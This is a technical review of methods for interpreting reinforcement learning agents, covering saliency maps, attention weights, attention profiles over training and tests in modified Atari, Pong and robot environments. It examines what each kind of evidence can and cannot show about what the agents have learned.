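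Mott and colleagues' experiment of pasting a fish into Seaquest adds evidence about behaviour, but Seaquest may be an undemanding test. When they trained agents whose attention did not depend on the memory of earlier steps, performance dropped significantly in six of seven games but improved substantially in Seaquest. They explain that Seaquest's enemies appear in a very specific pattern, so the game needs little sequential decision making.

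Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". But they also write that the agent scans possible future paths in Ms. Pacman and sets up "trip-wires" in Space Invaders that trigger an action when a bullet crosses them. These descriptions go well beyond identifying which pixels matter. They may be correct, but the maps alone can't confirm them.

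### Changing the game to test the explanation

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test such descriptions. From a set of 90 papers they collected 46 claims, found in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the salient areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence. (The survey includes six claims by Mott and colleagues but not the one they tested with the fish.)

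No test could disprove some of the claims. One states that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would show otherwise. Two of the three tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara, whose visualisations suggested that their agents had memorised positions. They added a pellet next to a path that their Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training. The agent ignored it and repeated its moves from training. When they turned the formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The added pellet showed that the Ms. Pacman agent had memorised, while a similar test showed the opposite in Mott and colleagues' agent.

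To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in this form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

They then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of the game in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state researchers can edit. Blurring pixels, by contrast, can produce an image that the game would never draw, and the network's output on such an image may mean little. They looked for changes that leave the relevant concept intact. For example, a tunnel is still a tunnel after the screen is reflected. Moving the agent to a new place may alter several relevant things at once. The agents were standard convolutional networks trained for 40 million steps.

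In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. A well-known explanation of agents' play is that they learn to aim for these tunnels. Stated in the required form, the explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

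In one frame, the tunnel was strongly salient. When Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks, the tunnel lost its strong saliency, and reflecting the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, but the pattern was still not symmetric. They concluded that the saliency depended strongly on location, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

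This refutes the claim that the saliency was a response to tunnels in general. The experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went, so it doesn't directly show that the agent can't aim at a reflected tunnel. This matters because saliency and behaviour didn't match in the next experiment.

**The score in Amidar.** Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues suggested two possible reasons: the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next action, since the game always unfolds in the same way. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

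- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They ran 50 samples and compared the first 1,000 steps. The altered scores reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in the normal game. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency (computed by masking whole objects) were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The text describes all but one of them as insignificant, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

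The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score made the agent play worse. But the maps were nearly identical at very different levels of play, so they could not show what the agent was using the score for.

In Amidar, enemies near the player looked more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify them and avoid collisions. Across 1,000 frames, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with the enemies' distance from the player. In blur-based maps, closer enemies tended to be slightly more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, a detectable correlation in the expected direction remained for only one of the five, at −0.13. The enemies' distance therefore probably did not cause most of the original pattern.

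Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their study covers two games and one training method, so it can't establish how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong, but it shows that plausible ones can fail when tested.

### Maps of random and memorising networks

A saliency map may look convincing even if it contains little information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. If a saliency method depends on what the network learned, its map should then change.

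Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The signs of their maps lost all correlation with those of the original maps almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomising. These methods multiply by the input, so their maps retain some of the image's structure. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar images.

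In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, as in the CIFAR10 experiment with random labels. Integrated gradients still traced the shapes of handwritten digits, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. A map can therefore highlight the right object even when the network has only memorised its training labels.

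*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the weight-randomising test depend on the task. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A method that fails the test on one set of pictures can therefore still be informative on another, which is a reason to run the test on the agent's own game. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) did so for several perturbation methods. It also included inverted copies of the maps in its comparisons, so that two maps differing only in sign would count as similar.

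### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights seem to avoid these problems because the network uses them to compute its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on networks that process text. Most of their networks had a recurrent encoder, which processes the text in both directions before the attention layer, so each word's vector already contains information about the words around it.

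"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to that word and the change in output when the word was removed. On seven text-classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was between 0.65 and 0.81 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, without mixing in information from the other words.

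Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output. In a negative film review, the network had placed most attention on the word "waste". They found alternative weights that shifted attention to "was" and produced the same prediction, so they argued that neither set of weights could be the explanation.

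Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parts that compute them and fitted a new set to each text separately, which leaves an enormous amount of freedom. The existence of another explanation also does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

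- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets this barely reduced performance (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, on a scale where 1 is perfect), so attention was unnecessary there and could not explain much.
- **Different random seeds.** They trained the same network eight times to see how much attention varies by chance. On one medical dataset, it varied so much for one class that the alternative weights looked less remarkable.
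- **Transferred weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words.

The trained adversary's attention differed substantially from the original model's on all four remaining datasets, with no loss of accuracy, although the difference was less extreme than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. When Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the adversarial attention weights to the simpler network, that network's score on film reviews fell to 0.700. On one dataset, about anaemia, the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones.

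In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and agreed that different attention can accompany the same predictions. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. They disputed the stronger conclusion that the weights are arbitrary, and the transfer experiment supports them on that point. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position after altering the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Higher attention sometimes went with a greater effect on the output, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effect better.

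For game-playing agents, the mixing of information matters most. Mott and colleagues' agent has a recurrent layer before its attention layer, like the networks for which Jain and Wallace found weak correlations. The cut-off test partly protects against this problem, but only at the level of grid cells that already contain mixed information.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when an instruction tells a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, its attention was nearly the same whether or not it followed the instruction. Attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

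### Current tests of faithfulness

Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2021, and later researchers have concentrated on measuring whether a map is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the most salient parts of the input first and records how quickly the output drops. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an insertion test, which starts with everything removed and restores the most salient parts first.

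In both tests, the researcher must choose what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this choice strongly affects which saliency method scores best. In a game with a black background, painting the ball black produces a frame that might occur in play, whereas covering it with a grey patch produces one that never does. The agent may respond very differently to the two frames, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement.

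A map for a single frame can also miss inputs that matter later. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) examined robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. For each method of ranking blocks of input by importance, it removed the top blocks (deletion) or kept only those blocks (insertion), then had the robot attempt the whole task again. Its own ranking, based on complete attempts, scored 0.810 on deletion and 0.104 on insertion. A ranking based on how much each block changed the immediate action scored 0.670 and 0.030. Both differences were statistically clear, but the low insertion scores mean that even the best ranking recovered little of the robot's success from the top blocks alone.

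*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps in reinforcement learning as primarily an exploratory tool and tries to make them more systematic by tracking attention profiles during training.

### The same map from different computations

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion tests check whether the highlighted pixels control the output, but not how the agent computes the output from those pixels. Better scores on these faithfulness tests would therefore not show that an agent has a structured model.

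A saliency map gives one number per pixel, but the same pixels can carry several quantities. If the map highlights the ball, for example, it doesn't show whether the paddle agent uses the ball's speed, height or downward acceleration. Bramlage and Cortese avoid this problem by giving their agents named quantities instead of pixels. In Seaquest, their agent at times combined the submarine's depth with its oxygen level, which they take as a sign that the agent is aware of how much oxygen surfacing uses. The attention weights show that the two quantities enter the computation together, but not what relation between them the agent has learned.

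Even a perfect saliency map of the right quantities doesn't show whether an agent has learned how its task works. Two paddle agents could read the ball's speed v and the ledge's height h from the pixels in the same way, with gravity fixed at 10 m/s². One sends the paddle to v√(h/5), the correct landing point. The other uses the linear approximation v(0.5 + 0.1h). At the training height of 5 m, both formulas give v. For small changes from there, both move the target by 1 m for each extra m/s of speed and by 0.1v m for each extra metre of height. Their gradient maps are therefore identical for every training ball. If the ledge is 20 m high and the ball leaves at 3 m/s, the first agent sends the paddle to 6 m and catches the ball, while the other sends it to 7.5 m and misses.

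## What a shift of attention during training shows

Agents that compute different things can produce the same saliency map, so a single map of a finished agent is weak evidence of what it computes. A series of maps made during training also shows which objects the network depended on at first, which it came to depend on later, and whether its score had already improved by then. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues measured such shifts in Atari games, a custom version of Pong and a simulated human arm. They also tested whether the agents' behaviour fitted the shifts, which most users of saliency maps don't do.

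### The attention profile

To compare maps across training, Beylier and colleagues reduce them to an attention profile, the share of saliency that falls on each object. They first label which pixels belong to the ball, the paddle and so on. Relevance propagation then divides the output score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, which gives neuron k a relevance rₖ. Starting again from each of the most relevant neurons (those that together hold 90 per cent of the total), it works back to the pixels. The profile is

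h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ rₖ(x) mₖ(o, x)

where x runs over N test inputs, k runs over the selected neurons, and mₖ(o, x) is the part of neuron k's relevance that lands on the pixels of object o. In words: for each neuron, add up the relevance inside the object and weight it by how much the neuron matters to the output. Then sum over the neurons and average over the inputs.

Suppose the paddle agent has two such neurons, with relevances 0.6 and 0.4. The first gets 70 per cent of its relevance from the ball and the second gets 20 per cent. The ball's share for that input is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

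The profile depends on the inputs, the labels and the network's weights. Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 labelled inputs at every checkpoint, so any change in the profile must come from the weights. If the inputs were new at each checkpoint, the bricks' share of attention in Breakout could fall only because a better player leaves fewer bricks on the screen. Fixed inputs also partly answer the objection that saliency maps mostly trace edges, since the edges stay the same throughout training.

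The profile can still change without a change in what the policy uses. It records each object's share of the total relevance, so the ball's share falls if the bricks gain relevance while the ball's own relevance stays the same. The saliency method may also favour large objects. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball received substantially more attention before the agent had learned anything.

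### Ball first, then bricks

The Atari experiments used ten agents for each of four algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C and QR-DQN. A2C, like PPO, trains a policy and a value function on fresh data. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns, not just their average. All the agents had the same network up to the output layer.

In Breakout, attention soon moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. This happened under all four algorithms and before the scores improved noticeably. Later the algorithms diverged, as the bricks regained most of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

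Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward

which is 0 if the change makes no difference and −1 if the agent no longer scores at all.

| Algorithm | Final score | Bricks' share of attention | Δr with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 200 | about 60% | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | about 60% | close to −1 |
| PPO | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 |
| A2C | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 |

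As a control, a similar number of pixels were altered in the score display and the wall, with no measurable effect on any of the agents. DQN and QR-DQN therefore collapsed because the bricks had changed, not because of unfamiliar pixels in general. QR-DQN and PPO had reached about the same score, so nobody could have predicted from their scores that QR-DQN would fail when the bricks changed colour.

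The profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. Separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The p-value was 0.01 for each game, the lowest possible with the test's 99 random reshufflings.

One possible cause is the replay buffer, because it lets DQN and QR-DQN train many times on rare but informative events. Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to a million steps, with three agents at each setting. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of attention from about 25 to 60 per cent, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because the algorithms differ in many ways at once.

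The 50 test frames came from A2C agents, half of them untrained, so a DQN's profile partly describes how it responds to positions it might rarely reach. Repeating the analysis with new frames gave the same overall pattern in Breakout, although some shares for DQN and QR-DQN differed in size. The heavy reliance on bricks also appeared with the three other saliency methods tested.

### A lookup table would shift in the same way

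The recolouring test confirms that the profile measures something real about the policy. It doesn't show what kind of policy the agent has learned.

A network could play Breakout by memorising the right move for every combination of ball and paddle position. Before training, its output depends on a random mixture of pixels, many of which belong to the bricks. As it memorises the moves, its output comes to depend on where the ball and paddle are, so saliency shifts to them.

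Most of the shift in the network's attention would also come before most of the improvement in its score, as Beylier and colleagues observed. Suppose that returning the ball takes ten correct moves in a row. When 80 per cent of the table's entries are right, the network returns only 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of the balls. When 95 per cent are right, it returns 60 per cent.

This network would also pass the recolouring test, because its table has no entry for the bricks. But an agent that plans its shots has to see which bricks remain, and a change of colour might ruin its play. The test shows which agents depend on the bricks' appearance, but an agent that fails could represent more of the game than one that passes.

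### Two balls

In their own version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues changed the reward and kept the pictures nearly the same. One variant adds a second ball that earns no reward. In another, the agent gets +1 for each return of the second ball and −1 for each miss. They trained 50 A2C agents on each variant. Attention settled mainly on the original ball when the second one earned no reward, and on the second ball when it did.

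They then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. Those that had never earned anything from the second ball had kept giving it some attention, and they still sometimes went for it, which the return curve would not have shown.

The match between attention and choice is good evidence that the profile is related to behaviour. But the agents compared had different rewards, and the reward could have shaped attention and choice separately. Comparing agents within one variant would be more informative, since it would show whether those with more attention on the second ball also choose it more often.

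Beylier and colleagues write that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences, but in the experiment in their appendix they trained 20 new agents per variant with the colours exchanged and measured attention. Attention followed the reward as before, so colour did not determine where it settled in training. The experiment did not test which ball a trained agent would choose if the colours changed afterwards.

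### Buttons that move

The simulated arm has 26 muscles and must press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a screen. The agent receives camera images and *proprioception*, the body's sense of its own joint angles, movements and forces. When the buttons stayed in place, PPO agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had overfitted to a redundant cue, because an agent that has learned where the buttons are needs to see only the screen.

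To check, the researchers trained ten agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm and compared them with ten agents trained on fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009). (The paper calls the t-test paired, but the p-value and effect size fit an unpaired test with ten agents per group, which is the appropriate test here.) Repeating the comparison with plain gradients gave a difference in the same direction, but the result was not conclusive.

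The agents with moving buttons paid more attention to the right objects but did far worse at the task, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4 for the other agents.

Beylier and colleagues say only that the result supports the interpretation that the original agents had overfitted. The support is weak, because the task itself changed. Reaching for a remembered place is a correct solution when the buttons are fixed, but an agent has to look at the buttons to succeed when they move. The two groups could therefore differ in attention whether or not the original agents would cope with a moved button.

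The direct test is to freeze an agent trained on fixed buttons, move one button by 10 cm and watch where the finger goes. If the finger lands on the old spot, the agent has memorised a location. If it follows the button, the agent uses vision, even though vision gets a smaller share of the attention. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports this test, although it would need no further training.

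The arm's inputs are named physical quantities. In the button task and in a second task, parking a remote-controlled car, attention to the arm's accelerations fell during training and attention to its velocities rose. This shift bears more directly on physics than one between groups of pixels, but it doesn't show how the agent combines velocity with other inputs. Learning the physics of a task means learning relations such as distances and velocities, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that profiles based on labelled objects may obscure these.

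### Human gaze as a yardstick

When nobody knows where a competent agent should look, expert players' gaze can serve as a standard. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and compared the agents' blur-based saliency maps with human gaze. Because agents reach positions that experts rarely do, they used a second network, trained on eye-tracking data, to predict where an expert would look. On a fixed set of 100 frames per game, the average correlation between the saliency maps and the predicted gaze maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after.

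The similarity to human gaze also rose with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that increase during training will correlate. Comparing finished agents from several other algorithms avoids this problem. In that comparison, the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.631 over five games.

However, human-like attention did not guarantee good decisions. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In these frames, the agents' attention was less human-like than usual in Montezuma's Revenge but more human-like in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent attended to its own character and a nearby ghost, as an expert would, and then ran into the ghost. Guo and colleagues describe such cases as the right attention with the wrong decision.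 A close threat probably draws the attention of both people and agents. If so, the similarity partly reflects how much danger the agent is in.

Attention also changed with the discount factor. In Breakout, agents with γ = 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while agents with γ = 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left. The ball moves the same way in both cases, so the difference reflects how far ahead the agents count rewards. Guo and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them, as Atrey and colleagues did.

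### How fast attention changes

Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proposes two measures of attention: *attention diversity*, which is how widely attention spreads over the picture, and *attention change rate*, which is how much it shifts over time. According to the paper, agents that train only on fresh data have higher change rates, which suggests "greater perceptual adaptability". But the paper gives no formula or values for the rate, so readers can't check this.

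A natural definition of the attention shift between two checkpoints would be half the sum of the absolute changes in the attention profile. If the shares of attention on the ball, paddle and background go from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shift is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. The reverse change, away from the ball, also gives 0.3. A network whose attention fluctuates without a trend could score higher than one that settles on the right object.

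Pandey's five agents also trained on only ten levels of CoinRun, and the paper reports no test on new levels. Agents in the earlier CoinRun experiments overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. So Pandey's agents could easily have memorised their ten levels, and a shift in their attention does not rule this out.

### Attention to what the agent cannot predict

Attention can even move to an object because the agent has no good model of it yet. The agent in Sahni and Isbell's *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization* (2021) sees only a small window of the scene and chooses where to place it, while a world model fills in the rest. The part of the agent that moves the window earns a reward equal to the model's error inside the window, so it learns to look where the predictions are worst. Once the model predicts a ball's flight well, looking at the ball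 brings little reward, so if such an agent keeps attending to the ball, its model of the ball may be poor.

The design shows that what attention means depends on what training rewards it for, although a movable window is not a saliency map and most agents have no such reward.

Attention to the cause of an event is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a video predictor, rather than a reinforcement learning agent, on footage from cameras worn by young children. Given one full frame and a few patches of a later one, the network predicts the rest of the later frame. In their physics test, a hand moves an object on a table. The network receives the starting frame, the hand's new position and some unchanged patches of background. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real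 outcome than to the starting frame. The network scored nearly 100 per cent in almost every category.

Several of the network's attention heads followed the hand while the network predicted the object. In the deeper layers, the moved object's patch attended disproportionately more to the hand than to the background or to random patches. But the hand is the only revealed part of the later frame that carries information about the movement, so any network that predicts the movement well has to use it. A network that shifted everything on the table along with the hand would also attend to the hand. The predictions can exclude that rule, because in some scenes a second object stands apart from the first and has to stay where it is. The network's predictions therefore give Aw and colleagues better evidence than its attention does.

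### Turning a shift into a prediction that can fail

An observed shift in attention is most useful as a source of hypotheses. During training, the Pong agents' attention moved from the score displays to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own. The agents may have begun to take the opponent's play into account, or they may have been using its paddle to judge the ball's height, since Beylier and colleagues programmed the opponent to stay level with the original ball. The following steps would test the first explanation.

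1. **Establish the shift.** Use fixed inputs, several training runs and at least two saliency methods. Train some agents with objects of a different size, to see how much of the shift depends on size alone.

2. **Write down rival explanations.** Include at least one that involves no model of the game.

3. **Find a change on which they disagree.** Here, the researcher can move the opponent's paddle away from the ball's height and leave everything else alone:

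| Why the opponent's paddle might be salient | Expected result of moving it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the ball's height from it | The agent's own paddle goes to the wrong height |
| The agent uses it to judge whether a point is coming | The predicted value changes, but the agent still meets the ball |
| The saliency method exaggerates its importance | Neither changes much |

The middle row matters because the attention profile comes from a layer that the policy and the value function share. An object can be salient because it affects the predicted value, even if it doesn't influence the agent's moves.

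4. **Predict the timing.** If the shift reflects a new reliance on the object, moving the object should have little effect at checkpoints before the shift and a clear effect afterwards. Compare the agent's moves and not just its score, because a beginner has hardly any score to lose.

5. **Add a control.** Make a change of similar size to an object that has little saliency, as Beylier and colleagues did with the wall in Breakout.

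6. **Fix the verdict in advance.** Decide how large an effect would count as support and how small an effect would refute the explanation. Then run the test on frozen agents.

To test whether an agent has a structured model, its makers have to predict how much its behavior will change, as well as in which direction. Suppose the paddle agent's attention shifts to the ledge, and its makers conclude that it now uses the ledge's height. They lower the ledge from 5 m to 1.25 m, which halves the fall time, so a ball at 3 m/s lands at 1.5 m. An agent that ignores the height still goes to 3 m and misses. An agent with the linear approximation v(0.5 + 0.1h) goes to about 1.9 m and catches the ball, because the paddle reaches 0.5 m to each side. If the makers count only catches, they will mistake the approximation for the correct law, so they should also record where the paddle went.

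## Testing the agent in changed environments

Lowering the ledge distinguishes between the explanations because each one predicts a different paddle position. Researchers can test other claims about an agent in the same way once they find a change for which the rival explanations predict different behavior. They write down the predictions, freeze the agent, and include a control change.

### Breaking a link that held throughout training

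A useful change separates things that always went together in training. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy called π0 on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. The policy had linked its actions to the viewpoint and ignored the instruction. This robot learned by imitation, but training with rewards can produce the same kind of shortcut.

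To measure how closely two factors u and v go together in the training data, Xing and colleagues use the normalised mutual information:

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is the entropy of a factor, which measures how much it varies, and I is how much information one factor gives about the other, both in bits. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. If two equally large datasets share no viewpoints or instructions, and the factors are independent within each dataset, the result is 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of both factors' entropies within both datasets. The robot saw one viewpoint and one instruction per dataset, so C is 0 and the result is 1. If each dataset had four viewpoints and four instructions, all equally common, each of these entropies would be 2 bits, C would be 8 and the result would fall to 1/3.

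In the paddle agent's training, every ball falls for one second, so speed and landing distance also have a normalised mutual information of 1. A test that changes the fall time breaks this link.

### Six balls for four policies

The table shows where each of the four policies sends the paddle in six tests. The ledge is always 5 m high, and gravity is 10 m/s² unless the table gives another value. The paddle reaches 0.5 m to each side.

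| Test | Ball lands at | Table | Rule | Tracker | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m/s | 2.6 m | 3 m | 2.6 m | 2.6 m | 2.6 m |
| 6 m/s | 6 m | 4 m (miss) | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 3 m/s, gravity 5 m/s² | 4.24 m | 3 m (miss) | 3 m (miss) | 4.24 m | 4.24 m |
| 4.24 m/s | 4.24 m | 4 m | 4.24 m | 4.24 m | 4.24 m |
| 3 m/s, ball hidden after 0.2 s | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 0.6 m (miss) | 3 m |
| 3 m/s, gravity 5 m/s², ball hidden after 0.2 s | 4.24 m | 3 m (miss) | 3 m (miss) | 0.6 m (miss) | 4.24 m |

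At 2.6 m/s, all four policies catch the ball, although the table's paddle is 0.4 m off. The table would catch the ball at any speed between 1 and 4 m/s, because the nearest stored speed is never more than 0.5 m/s away. Recording where the paddle stops would still reveal the error. At 6 m/s, the nearest stored speed is 4 m/s, so the table misses by 2 m.

Halving gravity lengthens the fall to √(2 × 5/5), or 1.41 seconds. A ball at 3 m/s now lands at 4.24 m, and the table and the rule both miss it by 1.24 m. The fourth test is the control for this one. A ball that leaves at 4.24 m/s under normal gravity follows the same path through the air but faster, so the two tests differ only in timing. Unfamiliar ball positions therefore can't explain why an agent catches the control ball but misses the low-gravity one.

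The tracker passes the gravity test without representing anything about the flight. To rule out the tracker, the researcher can hide the ball after 0.2 seconds, when the predictor has seen the three frames it needs, ideally at normal gravity first. The tracker then leaves the paddle at 0.6 m, where it last saw the ball, while the other three policies still catch the ball. If the agent sends the paddle somewhere unrelated, the empty screen may be confusing the network, and the researcher needs another way to limit what the agent sees. If the agent catches the hidden ball, the researcher can repeat the test at lower gravity, where only the predictor catches the ball.

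### New levels and a moved coin

Many generalisation tests in reinforcement learning use new levels of the same game. In the CoinRun experiments, an early example, the performance gap between training levels and new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew. Procgen, a later collection of computer-generated games that includes CoinRun, varies level layouts and the look of backgrounds and objects.

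Testing an agent on new levels can reveal that it memorised a sequence of moves, but not that it learned a shortcut that works in every level the generator produces. The test at 2.6 m/s has the same weakness, since the rule "go to distance v" passes it. CoinRun has such a shortcut, because the player is supposed to reach a coin that is at the end of the level in training. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) recounts that di Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents learn to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin if it is somewhere else.

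Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The low reward shows that the agent has not learned to go for the coin, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent handles jumps and obstacles. A researcher who looks only at the score could easily mistake a wrong goal for a poor model of the game.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents acquire. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. During this training, "go to the cross", "go to anything red" and "go to the red cross" all earn the same reward. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 trained on one object and 96 on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put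 each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and predicted

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the agent should choose A 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Agents also continued to favour features of their first object after training on the second. Two agents with the same final task can therefore behave differently in the same test, so a tester needs to know the whole training history.

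Consistent choices don't show that an agent represents a goal internally, because a network that simply responds more strongly to crosses than to rings would also choose consistently.

### Pong without a helpful opponent

In Atari's Pong, as in the custom version, the opponent follows the ball, so an agent could judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Saliency maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so they can't show whether the agent judges the height from the ball itself or from the opponent's paddle.

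Delfosse and colleagues tested this by keeping the opponent still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent has hit it back. Because the game's source code isn't public, they made this change by overwriting the game's memory as it ran. Pong stores the opponent's height in two memory cells, and changing one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step, so researchers should check that a change appears on the screen before interpreting the result.

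The average score of PPO agents fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Other PPO agents trained with the motionless opponent reached 18.1, so the algorithm can learn the modified game. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents rely heavily on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. They cite earlier work in which agents also failed to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden.

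This is strong evidence that the agents depend on the opponent, but the score alone doesn't show how. The network might also react in some arbitrary way to an opponent far from the ball, because that is unusual. Recording the agent's own paddle position would help here too. If the researcher moves the opponent up by ten pixels, an agent that reads the ball's height from the opponent's position should shift its own paddle by a predictable amount.

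### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested six pixel-based algorithms on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, though not every algorithm on every game. Nearly all of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and received no training on the variations. Most of the variations make the game easier or should make no difference, because a drop in score is hard to interpret if the changed game is harder.

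The table gives some of the scores, with the original game first and the changed game second. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results. IMPALA is an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
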